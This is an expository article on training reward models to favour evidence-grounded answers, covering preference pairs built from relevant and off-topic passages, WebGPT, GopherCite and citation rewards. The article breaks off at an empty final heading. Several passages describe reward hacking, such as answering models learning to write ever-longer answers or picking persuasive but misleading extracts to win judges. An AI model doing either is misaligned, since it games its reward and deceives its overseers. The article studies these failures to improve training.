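# Training reward models to prefer answers grounded in supplied evidence, using off-topic passages as negatives

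## What a reward model does and what it means for an answer to be grounded

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single score meant to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or to train the model that writes the answers (the answering model). Most reward models learn from overall judgments that combine accuracy, tone, length and confidence. People who get sources along with an answer usually also want the sources to support it.

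*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, by Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023), proposed a way to train reward models to prefer grounded answers. A language model answers the same question twice, once with relevant passages and once with irrelevant ones, and the reward model learns to score the first answer higher. Nobody has to judge each pair by hand, because the passages supplied determine which answer should be preferred. It is less clear what a reward model learns from such pairs, and examining that requires knowing how reward models learn and what "grounded" might mean.

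### Learning a score from pairs

Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

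The second step uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Comparing answers is much easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why the method works. A person or another language model can mark the answers. In the method of Rosset and colleagues, the procedure that produced the two answers determines which one is preferred.

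The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to question $x$ the scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

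If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the preferred answers in the data tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions. A high score therefore shows that the model ranks an answer above some other answer, but not that the answer is good. The labels also don't record why the labeller preferred an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference data are judgements, not ground truth, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on that labeller's choices will learn to give confident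 answers higher scores. The model can learn to reward any feature of the text that predicts which answer the labeller prefers, whether or not the developers intended it.

### Picking answers and training on them

The simpler use of the scores is best-of-n sampling. The answering model writes, say, sixteen answers to one question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the answering model unchanged. All the extra computation happens when the question is answered. Chat products that use more computation on hard queries rely on related techniques.

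A reward model can also be used to train the answering model. In reinforcement learning, the answering model writes answers, receives their scores as rewards, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. Rejection sampling, which falls between ranking and reinforcement learning, keeps the top-scoring answers and trains the model to imitate them. The same reward model can be used for both ranking and training, as in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a system that browsed the web and answered with references. Rosset and colleagues used their reward model only for ranking, and considered training an answering model outside the scope of their paper.

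A flaw in the reward model does more harm in training than in selection. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers. In best-of-n selection, the worst it can do is pick the longest of sixteen answers that the answering model would have written anyway. But an answering model trained on that reward learns to write longer and longer answers. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

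### Answering with passages in view

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using fetched passages. A retriever, which may be a web search engine or an index that matches the question to passages of similar meaning, returns a handful of passages. Software places them next to the question in the answering model's input, often with an instruction to cite them by number, and the model writes an open-book answer. Without passages, the same model writes a closed-book answer from memory, meaning what training left in its parameters. Several studies that Rosset and colleagues cite found that retrieval reduces invented statements, but it does not eliminate them. The retriever may return off-topic passages, which do not help to answer the question, and the model may blend its memory with the passages so smoothly that a reader cannot tell which sentences came from which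 source.

The following example is invented. A user asks, "Why does bread dough rise?" Two passages are on hand:

- **Passage R** (relevant): Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy network of wheat proteins, traps the gas.
- **Passage O** (off-topic): In eighteenth-century Paris the price of bread followed the harvest. After a bad year a loaf could cost more than half of a labourer's daily wage.

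### Relevance, faithfulness, attribution and truth

*Relevance* is whether an answer or a passage addresses the question asked. Rosset and colleagues instructed their human judges that an answer should stay on topic and address the intent of the question. Some published relevance figures describe the passages rather than the answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluation, measured the relevance of the retrieved text because annotated data on answer relevance were not readily available.

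*Faithfulness* is whether the supplied evidence supports what the answer says, regardless of whether the evidence is true. The supplied evidence is the set of passages given to the answering model, the reward model or both. *Who Judges the Judge?* calls faithfulness groundedness. Rosset and colleagues use "groundedness" more strictly, also requiring that the sources be reliable and the answer at least be truthful. Here, groundedness means only support by the supplied evidence, because the stricter sense includes truth and so makes support and truth hard to study separately.

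*Attribution* is linking a claim to a source that is said to support it, usually by a citation or a quotation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave the standard test for such a link, which is sound if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. The test therefore allows a little reasoning, and by design it doesn't assess whether P is right.

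*Truth* is whether things are as the answer says they are.

Each of these can hold when the other three fail. Take some bad replies to the dough question:

- "Dough rises because salt swells in the warmth", with no citation, is relevant and has nothing else going for it.
- "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" is true, and that is all.
- "Parisian bakers earned their wages in salt (Passage R)" has an attribution, attached to a claim that is false, off the subject and absent from R.
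- Now suppose that Passage O contained a wrong price and a reply repeated it without a citation. That reply would be faithful to O, and also irrelevant, unattributed and false.

A case related to the last one matters more in practice. If R wrongly named the gas as oxygen, an answer that repeated the mistake and cited R would be relevant, faithful and properly attributed, but wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also note that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation when the cited document contains false information.

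### Four answers about bread

Four less eccentric answers will do most of the work from here on.

- **Answer A**, which the answering model wrote from R: "Dough rises because yeast ferments its sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps (Passage R)."
- **Answer B**, which it wrote from O alone: "After bad harvests, bread in Paris could cost a labourer more than half of a day's wage (Passage O)."
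- **Answer C**, which it wrote from memory: "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and makes carbon dioxide, and the gluten holds the bubbles in."
- **Answer D**, which is A with one more sentence: "In a warm kitchen it often doubles in size in about an hour (Passage R)."

| Answer | Relevant? | Faithful? | Attributed? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, to R | Yes, to R | Yes |
| B | No | Yes, to O | Yes, to O | Yes |
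| C | Yes | Depends on what is supplied: R supports it, O does not | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Except for the rising time | Yes, but the second citation is unsound | Yes |

All four are true, so checking them against a good encyclopaedia would not distinguish A from B.

Faithfulness alone does not separate the two answers either, because A is faithful to R and B is equally faithful to O. The method of Rosset and colleagues is meant to produce this result. Its prompt for the rejected answer told the model to use *only* the information in the poor passages, even if its own knowledge seemed better. A model that follows this instruction produces something like B, an accurate report of useless material. Each answer lacks support only when it is judged against the other's passage, so a ranking of A over B on faithfulness has to specify the passage.

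Answer C raises a different problem because it reads just like an answer written from R. R supports every claim in it. If "(Passage R)" were added at the end, the citation would pass the test of Rashkin and colleagues, although R had no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. In their experiment, this accounted for up to 57% of citations. They call a citation "faithful" only if the source both supports the statement and helped to cause it, and nobody can check the second condition by reading the answer.

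Taking the evidence away can reveal that a model is answering from memory, without any need to look inside the model. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with a passage that lacked the key information. A model that still answered correctly without that information was probably drawing on memory, which the researchers call internal knowledge leakage. This does no harm to a user who only wants the correct answer, but it is a failure when the user asked what a particular set of documents supports, even if the answer is right.

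The fault in Answer D is the sentence that adds a rising time. The time is plausible, useful and, for many recipes, correct, but R neither states it nor gives figures from which a reader could work it out, so the claim is unfaithful under any reasonable standard. Similar cases are less clear-cut, and automatic metrics can be too strict about them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) ran RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, on twenty hand-labelled responses. Every response scored below full marks, including five that the human judge considered clean. The metric treated anything the passage did not state as unsupported, even arithmetic on supplied figures and the admission "I don't have that information". Harrison's age would probably fail by that standard too.

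### Why A beats B too easily

Ordinary preference training does not seem to teach reward models to judge whether evidence supports an answer. *ContextualJudgeBench* tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers given a passage. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ran this test on a range of open-weight language models and specialist reward models, and most scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Many preferred the shorter answer, and many preferred an attempted answer to a refusal even when the passage was insufficient. These results are a good reason to use training pairs that specifically target grounding in evidence.

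A and B make such a pair, but they are too easy to rank correctly. The question is about dough, and A mentions dough, yeast and gluten, while B mentions Paris and wages. A reward model that matches the topic of the answer to the topic of the question will rank A first every time, even with both passages deleted from its input.

Rosset and colleagues ran something close to this check. One of their reward models, trained on a mixture that included relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs, ranked the answer from relevant passages higher in 91.4% of held-out pairs without any passages in its input, and in 98.4% with the relevant passages included. The model therefore reached most of its accuracy without the passages. The seven-point gain may not come from checking claims either, because a passage about yeast also makes it easier to recognize an answer about Paris as off topic.

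Similar shortcuts appear in other models. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied mathematics reward models trained on whether solutions were correct rather than on preference pairs. When a reward model picked the best of sixteen solutions without the problem statement, average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 66.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy with no reward model was 64.4%, so most of the benefit remained without the question. The models still used the question when it was present, since scores changed when the researchers altered its numbers. Zhang and colleagues saw a related failure in answering models. When the answerable and unanswerable training examples came from different datasets, the models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the passage was sufficient.

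Training reinforces any feature that ranks the answers correctly. Topic alone is enough to rank A above B, so a reward model can learn to prefer A without ever comparing an answer with a passage.

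## How WebGPT and GopherCite used human judgements of sourced answers

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) trained reward models on answers that came with sources, and both relied mainly on people to judge which answer was better. Their language models are long out of date, but the projects show how much of a careful human judgement about evidence is lost when it is reduced to a single preference. GopherCite's training data also included pairs that used irrelevant text as a negative, an early example of the technique. These pairs prevented the reward model from ranking one answer above another without using the passages.

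### How WebGPT found its references

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a short summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It replied with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or going back. The quote command copied an extract from the page and saved it as a reference, with the page's title and domain name.

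Browsing stopped when the model issued a stop command, or when it reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the extracts. The model then received the question and the extracts and wrote an answer of about a paragraph with numbered citations.

GPT-3 could not use these commands at first, so contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations, which took about fifteen minutes each. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". After training on the demonstrations, the model could browse and answer in the same way.

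The references were mainly meant to help the human judges. It is hard to decide whether an arbitrary technical claim is true, and two judges may go about it quite differently. It is easier to decide whether an extract supports the claim, and the researchers could write down a procedure for that. They did not ask the judges to do their own research.

### What the judges were asked and what the reward model learned

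The same pool of contractors produced 21,548 comparisons. In each one, a judge read two answers to the same question, each with its own references and usually both written by versions of the model. A comparison took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, the judge rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked every claim for support and relevance to the question, rated the two answers against each other on several criteria, and then gave one overall rating.

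The instructions suggested basing the overall rating first on whether the answer contained unsupported information, and then on whether it addressed the core question. Extra helpful information came next, followed by coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant material came last, except in extreme cases.

"Supported" was a broader standard here than faithfulness. A claim passed if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. A judge could have accepted the rising time in Answer D, which Passage R does not mention, because most people who bake know roughly how long dough takes. But the standard was stricter in that an extract from an unreliable page did not count as support.

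Judges marked relevance and support separately on the form, but Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall rating, which they reduced to better, worse or equally good. For most of the project, judges had to complete the whole form for only one comparison in ten. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other markings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

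About 16,000 comparisons went into training the final reward models, and the other 5,500 were for evaluation. The reward model took the question, the extracts and the answer as input and returned a score, so it could have compared the answer with the extracts. However, the overall rating did not show whether an answer had lost on support, relevance or style. The ratings were also noisy, with two judges agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learned to predict the overall approval of people who had been told to care about support. OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, and later researchers have tested their own reward models on them.

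### What selection added to WebGPT

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, browsing separately for each answer, and returned the one with the highest score. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Only the first result involves sourcing. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers, hired new judges and gave them much shorter instructions. The 69% therefore shows that people liked the text of the answers, regardless of how good the evidence was.

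The reward model was more useful for choosing answers than for training. Judges preferred the answer it scored highest out of 64 to a single answer from the same language model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model gave a smaller advantage, 58%, and added little when combined with selection. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge what it found afterwards, and that reinforcement learning seemed more likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

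The WebGPT researchers also worried that the model could earn a high score by quoting convincing extracts that misrepresented the wider evidence, since it chose the extracts judges would use to assess its answers. A judge who sees only those extracts is unlikely to notice what is missing. The researchers saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions built into a question, and expected it to get worse with more capable models. As one remedy, they proposed debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

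### GopherCite's word-for-word quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite. Software sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave long stretches of the resulting pages to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, which did not browse itself. The model wrote a short answer, then a page title and a quotation in a fixed format. A constraint on its output forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model could not invent quotations, but it could still pick one that did not support its answer.

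Gopher generated the demonstrations for GopherCite, so people didn't have to write them. The researchers showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked people to pick out the good ones. About 5,000 of the selected answers were enough to teach the format.

The raters judged two properties of each answer before choosing the one they preferred. A *plausible* answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply. A *supported* answer came with a quotation sufficient to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. These are close to relevance and faithfulness, and GopherCite's outputs show how they come apart:

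- A user asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that Castleford is home to the Castleford Tigers. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither the river nor the county.
- Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds there. The quotation said exactly that. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing.

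If only one answer had both properties, raters were to prefer it. The researchers required raters for the training data to agree with the researchers' own ratings at least 85% of the time, and 113 people passed.

Menick and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the raters' preferences and, as a second target, whether each answer was *both* plausible and supported. This single yes-or-no label was more informative than WebGPT's overall rating, but it did not identify which property a bad answer lacked. The model's input included the question, the answer and the chosen quotation, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted this input to match what the raters saw, so the model, like the raters, could miss selective quotation.

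### GopherCite's results and its option to decline

The main measure was the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues measured this share on 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 from ELI5.

| How GopherCite produced the answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after supervised training | 50.4% | 36.4% |
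| One answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, after supervised training | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of 16, after reinforcement learning | not reported | 66.9% |

With so few questions, the margins of error are six to eight percentage points either way. Selection still made a large difference, as it did for WebGPT. On Natural Questions, the best system came close to the 83.5% scored by reference answers with evidence chosen by human annotators.

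GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a chosen threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were plausible and supported.

A fixed threshold only works if a score means roughly the same thing from one question to the next, and training on pairs alone does not guarantee this. The second training target may have helped, since it applied to each answer separately.

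An answer can be supported by its quoted evidence and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. People rarely write that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has little evidence for the true answer.

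### The same answer with a fake quotation

People compared 27,425 of the 33,242 pairs in the reward model's training set. Menick and colleagues built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. FEVER's creators altered Wikipedia sentences to produce claims, and annotators then marked whether Wikipedia supported or refuted each claim and recorded the relevant evidence.

The researchers turned claims into questions either by using a template, such as "Is it true that...?", or by prompting Gopher to write a question. For example, the claim that Roman Atwood is a content creator became "Who is Roman Atwood?" They then made pairs in two ways.

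Some pairs had the same quotation but opposite answers, one affirming the claim and the other denying it, and the FEVER label determined which was preferred. Other pairs had the same answer, with the real supporting quotation preferred over a fake one made from random sentences.

In the bread example, a fake-quotation pair would contain Answer A twice, once with Passage R attached and once with Passage O. The two versions differ only in their passages, so a reward model that doesn't use the passages has to give both the same score and can't do better than chance.

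The reward model can still use the evidence without checking whether it supports the answer. A quotation made from random sentences is usually off-topic, so the model can reject it based on the mismatch in subject alone. The pairs with opposite answers prevent this, because both answers are on the same topic and come with the same quotation. However, a reward model that has already learned who Roman Atwood is could choose correctly from memory.

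Another GopherCite test shows roughly how easy random sentences are to reject. Menick and colleagues took correct answers to Natural Questions and attached to each a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Raters judged only 3.5% of these to be plausible and supported. The share rose to 51.3% when the attached sentence was the one closest in wording to the question and answer. Many of the closely worded sentences that raters rejected must have looked relevant without proving the answer, which would have made them much harder negatives.

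The GopherCite researchers checked 50 of the FEVER pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time. They did not report how many pairs were of each kind, or how the reward model would have performed without them. The fake quotations are therefore a precedent for training with irrelevant text, but we can't tell from the paper whether they helped.

### How the training pairs compare

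| | WebGPT | GopherCite, human-rated pairs | GopherCite, fake-quotation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence? | The answering model, while browsing | The answering model, from pages found by Google Search | FEVER's annotators choose the real quotation; software builds the fake one |
| Who labels the pair? | Contractors | Screened crowd workers | Nobody; the construction sets the label |
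| What differs within the pair? | The answer and usually its references | The answer, its quotation or both | Only the quotation |
| What does the reward model see? | Question, extracts and answer | Question, answer and chosen quotation | Question, answer and attached quotation |

The human-rated pairs contain mistakes that answering models actually make, such as the missing river in the Castleford quotation, but the two answers may also differ in length, style and completeness. The fake-quotation pairs remove these differences but contain an error that search engines are unlikely to produce.

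In Rosset and colleagues' pairs, both the answer and the evidence change, which allows the topic shortcut that GopherCite prevented by keeping the answer fixed.

### From human judges to automatic citation rewards

In a third project, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) also used human judges, but kept their judgements of different types of error separate instead of merging them. The judges marked the exact stretches of an answer that were irrelevant, or that the supplied passages contradicted or could not verify, and noted what information was missing. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. They gave the passages to the factuality model but not to the relevance model, because they reasoned that it did not need them.

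When Wu and colleagues left out the factuality reward, the model tended to answer without using the passages and made up a lot of information. When they left out the relevance reward, it wrote very long answers with much copied text. People took about six minutes per question to mark errors, no longer than they took to compare whole answers.

Later work has increasingly replaced human judges with a support checker, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used one in reinforcement learning. A statement earned 0.5 points if it contained a known correct answer. It earned another 0.5 if the cited documents supported it, and lost 0.5 if the citation was wrong. A further reward taught the model to refuse to answer when the documents were insufficient.

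For an eight-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, this training raised the citation score on one dataset from 74.7 to 88.0 out of 100. But the formula checks citations only on statements that contain a known correct answer. If the known answer to the dough question were "carbon dioxide", the formula would not penalize the unsupported rising time in Answer D.

Developers of systems that write long research reports need to check more than the statements with known answers, and they often use a general language model as the judge. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the judge gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It separately checks whether the cited text is relevant. An uncited claim gets full marks only if the judge rates it as not needing a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar scale, on which a statement can count as partly supported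 even if a small part of it contradicts the source.

These rewards are reliable only if the judge is accurate. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with citation-based rewards. People reviewed 164 of its judge's decisions about citations, taken from only ten runs of the agent, and agreed with 95.1% of them.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models on 624 cited claims, many containing planted errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. Such cases were common by design. Although 79.3% of the sources were relevant, only 18.4% supported their claims. At least six in ten citations were therefore relevant without giving support, and a reward for relevance alone would have approved all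 of them.

The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest kinds of planted errors and nearly all of the most obvious ones. Their main fault was being too strict. Depending on the model, they rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Leung and colleagues warn that an answering model trained with such a judge might learn to cite too little or hedge too much.

It is also possible to do without a separate judge. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure how much the answering model itself depends on the text it cites. If $r$ is a statement, $E$ the cited sentences and $C$ everything supplied, the reward is

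$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the model would probably write the statement given only the cited sentences. The second is low if the model would be unlikely to write the statement once those sentences are removed. With both bread passages supplied, citing R for Answer A should therefore score higher than citing O. This method comes closer than a support checker to measuring whether the source helped produce the answer. However, a model that learned how yeast works during training might still be likely to write the statement without R, and then even a sound citation would score low.

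Chuang and colleagues used this reward to build preference pairs in which the statements were identical and only the citations differed, much as in GopherCite's fake-quotation pairs. They trained the answering model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, the model's citation score rose from 64.1 to 71.5 out of 100. They also tried negatives that were easier to make, randomly shifting the model's citations to other sentences. Training on those pairs cut the score to 41.6. They argued that the score fell because random shifts do not resemble the citation errors that models normally make.

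## Building preference pairs from relevant and irrelevant passages

The pairs in SelfCite differed only in the citations attached to a finished answer. Rosset and colleagues instead replaced the passages given to ChatGPT, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and had it write a new answer from the replacements.

These pairs were one part of a larger scheme. The researchers wanted a reward model whose preferences followed principles that they could write down. They called the principles axioms and devised a way of making training pairs for each of the six:

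- Usefulness: an answer with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums, beats one with fewer.
- Relevance: an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- Groundedness: an answer written with passages from a Bing search beats a closed-book answer.
- Truthfulness: a sound answer beats one that ChatGPT has deliberately corrupted.
- Relevant vs. Irrelevant Grounding: an answer written from relevant passages beats one written from irrelevant passages.
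- Thoroughness: an answer that merges the two most upvoted answers beats less popular ones.

Only Relevant vs. Irrelevant Grounding supplies the answering model with off-topic passages.

### From one question to seven pairs

The questions came from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of search questions and web documents. People had labelled some of the documents as relevant, usually about one per question. Rosset and colleagues proceeded as follows:

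1. They used ANCE, a retrieval model that places texts with similar meanings close together, to measure how similar each document was to the question.
2. The *k* most similar documents, plus any that people had labelled relevant, formed the relevant set.
3. Documents whose similarity fell below a threshold formed the irrelevant set. No document could belong to both sets.
4. ChatGPT wrote one answer from the relevant set, which became the preferred answer, and one from the irrelevant set, which became the rejected answer.
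5. The researchers also took two passages from each set and entered them in the training data as if they were answers.

Bing had supplied the passages for the open-book answers, but here the researchers needed retrieval scores to make sure that one set of passages was worse than the other. They don't give values for *k* or the threshold, or explain how they chose among the documents below it. Nearly every document in a large collection falls below any sensible threshold for a given question, so many different selections would fit their description.

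Each of the 44,000 questions got six items this way: two answers, two relevant passages and two irrelevant ones. Going by the researchers' description, these make seven preference pairs.

| Preferred item | Rejected item | Pairs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from relevant passages | Answer from irrelevant passages | 1 |
| Answer from relevant passages | Irrelevant passage | 2 |
| Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | 4 |

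If every question produced all seven pairs, the total is 308,000, and only 44,000 of them compare two answers. Four of the seven pairs contain no answer and rank a relevant passage above an irrelevant one, like the data developers use to train search engines. Two more compare a written answer with a raw off-topic passage, which a reward model can reject without consulting any evidence. Rosset and colleagues added these comparisons specifically to teach relevance, and the reward model did get better at ranking MS MARCO passages. Only the remaining pair, which compares two answers, could teach faithfulness.

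### Two prompts with different demands

ChatGPT wrote each answer in that pair from a different prompt. Rosset and colleagues say that the prompt for the rejected answer included worse passages and instructed the model to keep to them. The prompts they print also differ in other ways.

| | Prompt for the preferred answer | Prompt for the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied | Relevant | Irrelevant |
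| The model's own knowledge | No restriction | Forbidden, even if it seems better than the passages |
| Unhelpful passages | Avoid them | No guidance |
| Citations | Required for any passages used | Required |
| Quality of the answer | Useful, thorough, well structured and concise, with facts, figures, dates or other checkable details | No guidance |

A reward model could learn from any of these differences. The preferred answer will tend to be better organised and contain more names and dates because its prompt required this. When the researchers built the pairs for their relevance principle, they drew the wrong answers in proportion to upvotes so that length, style and links would not identify them. They describe no such control for the two prompts here.

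ChatGPT was told to use only the supplied passages when it wrote the answers that the reward model would learn to score lower, but not when it wrote the preferred answers. For those, it could add its own knowledge, and the wording even made using the passages optional. This is odd because a developer who wants grounded answers would normally tell the model to use only the passages.

In the bread example, the preferred prompt could easily have produced Answer D, which explains the yeast correctly but adds a rising time that is not in Passage R. The rejected prompt would probably have produced something like Answer B, whose claims all come from Passage O. The pair would then rank an answer with one unsupported claim above an answer with none.

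As with A and B, whether the label favours the more faithful answer depends on which passage the answers are compared with. If the reward model compares each answer with the passages ChatGPT had when writing it, B is more faithful, but the label favours D. A reward model that strictly counted unsupported claims would choose B, against the label, and training would push it to be less strict. If the reward model compares both answers with Passage R, D has a good deal of support and B has none, so the label favours the more faithful answer, although the reward model could still choose correctly from the topic alone.

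It is hard to know how much the instruction changed the rejected answers, but experiments on other models suggest a modest effect. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on counterfactual passages, which support an answer that contradicts what the models learned in training. Telling the models to answer only from the passage raised their average score from 60.3 to 62.5 out of 100. It made no difference on ordinary passages. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and gave short answers, and ChatGPT may have followed the instruction more closely. Still, some of the rejected answers probably also contain material remembered from training.

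The rejected prompt also lacks an instruction for what to do when the passages cannot answer the question, which is the situation it creates. ChatGPT could have reported the off-topic material, as in Answer B, or disobeyed and answered from memory, as in Answer C. It could also have abstained by replying that the passages do not explain why dough rises. That would be a faithful and honest response to Passage O, but using it as the rejected half of a pair would train the reward model to score abstentions low.

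Nobody outside the project can easily find out how often each of these happened. Rosset and colleagues print sample answers for three of their other principles but none for this one. They wrote in their abstract that they intended to release the data, but Corby Rosset's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists the reward model and a separate collection of research questions, not the training pairs.

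### What the human judges preferred

Before training, Rosset and colleagues checked each type of pair with human judges. The judges could see definitions of all the principles and chose the answer they preferred overall, without ties. They also scored each answer from 1 to 10.

On 200 pairs, the judges preferred the answer from relevant passages to the one from irrelevant passages 89.0% of the time, and scored it 3.4 points higher on average. When they compared open-book answers with closed-book ones on 556 pairs, they preferred the open-book answer only 57.4% of the time, and scored it half a point higher on average. The researchers examined these cases and found that ChatGPT could often answer well without any passages. They suspected that Stack Exchange questions rarely need outside evidence, or that ChatGPT's training data already included the site.

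ChatGPT's answers suffered little when the passages were taken away, but a lot when it was given useless passages and forbidden to use anything else. So the judges behind the 89% agreement were probably reacting more to how bad the rejected answer was than to how well the preferred answer used its evidence. The comparison is loose, because the open-book pairs used Stack Exchange questions and the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs used MS MARCO. Even so, the 89% shows only that the labels usually match people's overall preferences, not that people preferred those answers for being grounded.

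### How open-book answers survived the cut-off

Rosset and colleagues set a rule to remove any type of pair from training if people chose the supposedly better answer less than 70% of the time. People did so for only 57.4% of the pairs comparing open-book with closed-book answers, so that type should have been removed. Yet their summary of the training data lists 35,000 questions under groundedness, with two added answers each.

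The rule probably removed certain types of pair but left the principle in place. Open-book answers were also paired with other answers, and those pairs passed. Closed-book answers were paired with these same alternatives, so comparing the two sets of pairs can show how much the evidence contributed.

| Opponent | Judges preferred the open-book answer | Judges preferred the closed-book answer |
|---|---|---|
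| Worst human answer | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Answer to a related question | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Deliberately corrupted answer | 74.5% | 71.9% |

Closed-book answers won nearly as often as open-book answers, and slightly more often against answers to related questions. The surviving pairs therefore reward open-book answers mostly for qualities that good closed-book answers share, such as staying on the subject. The only comparison that isolated the benefit of having passages failed the test.

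It would have passed if the researchers had relied on GPT-4 as the judge, which preferred the open-book answer in 71.2% of the same 556 pairs. That preference may reflect merits that people missed or a stronger bias toward answers that look sourced. The results can't show which.

Without that comparison, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant passages is the scheme's main source of training signal about evidence, apart from the corrupted answers. What the reward model can learn from this contrast depends heavily on how irrelevant the passages are.

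### Four passages that could produce the rejected answer

The threshold Rosset and colleagues use could allow very different passages into the irrelevant set. The table below gives four invented passages for the dough question, ranging from one that is plainly irrelevant to one that should not be in the set.

| Passage supplied for the rejected answer | What an obedient model would write | What the reward model needs in order to reject it |
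|---|---|---|
| The price of bread in eighteenth-century Paris | A sentence about harvests and wages | To notice the change of subject |
| Advice on where to leave dough and for how long | A sentence about warm kitchens and damp cloths | To notice that it gives no cause |
| An old manual that credits air beaten in by kneading | "Dough rises because kneading traps air" | To know the chemistry or compare the answer with Passage R |
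| A second account of yeast, gas and gluten | Much the same as Answer A | Nothing will do, because the label is wrong |

The reward model's task gets harder from the first row to the third. Reading the evidence helps only with the kneading passage, and even there a reward model that already knows about yeast could choose correctly without reading it. That passage also makes the two sources conflict, and the label is right only because the manual is wrong.

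### Random passages

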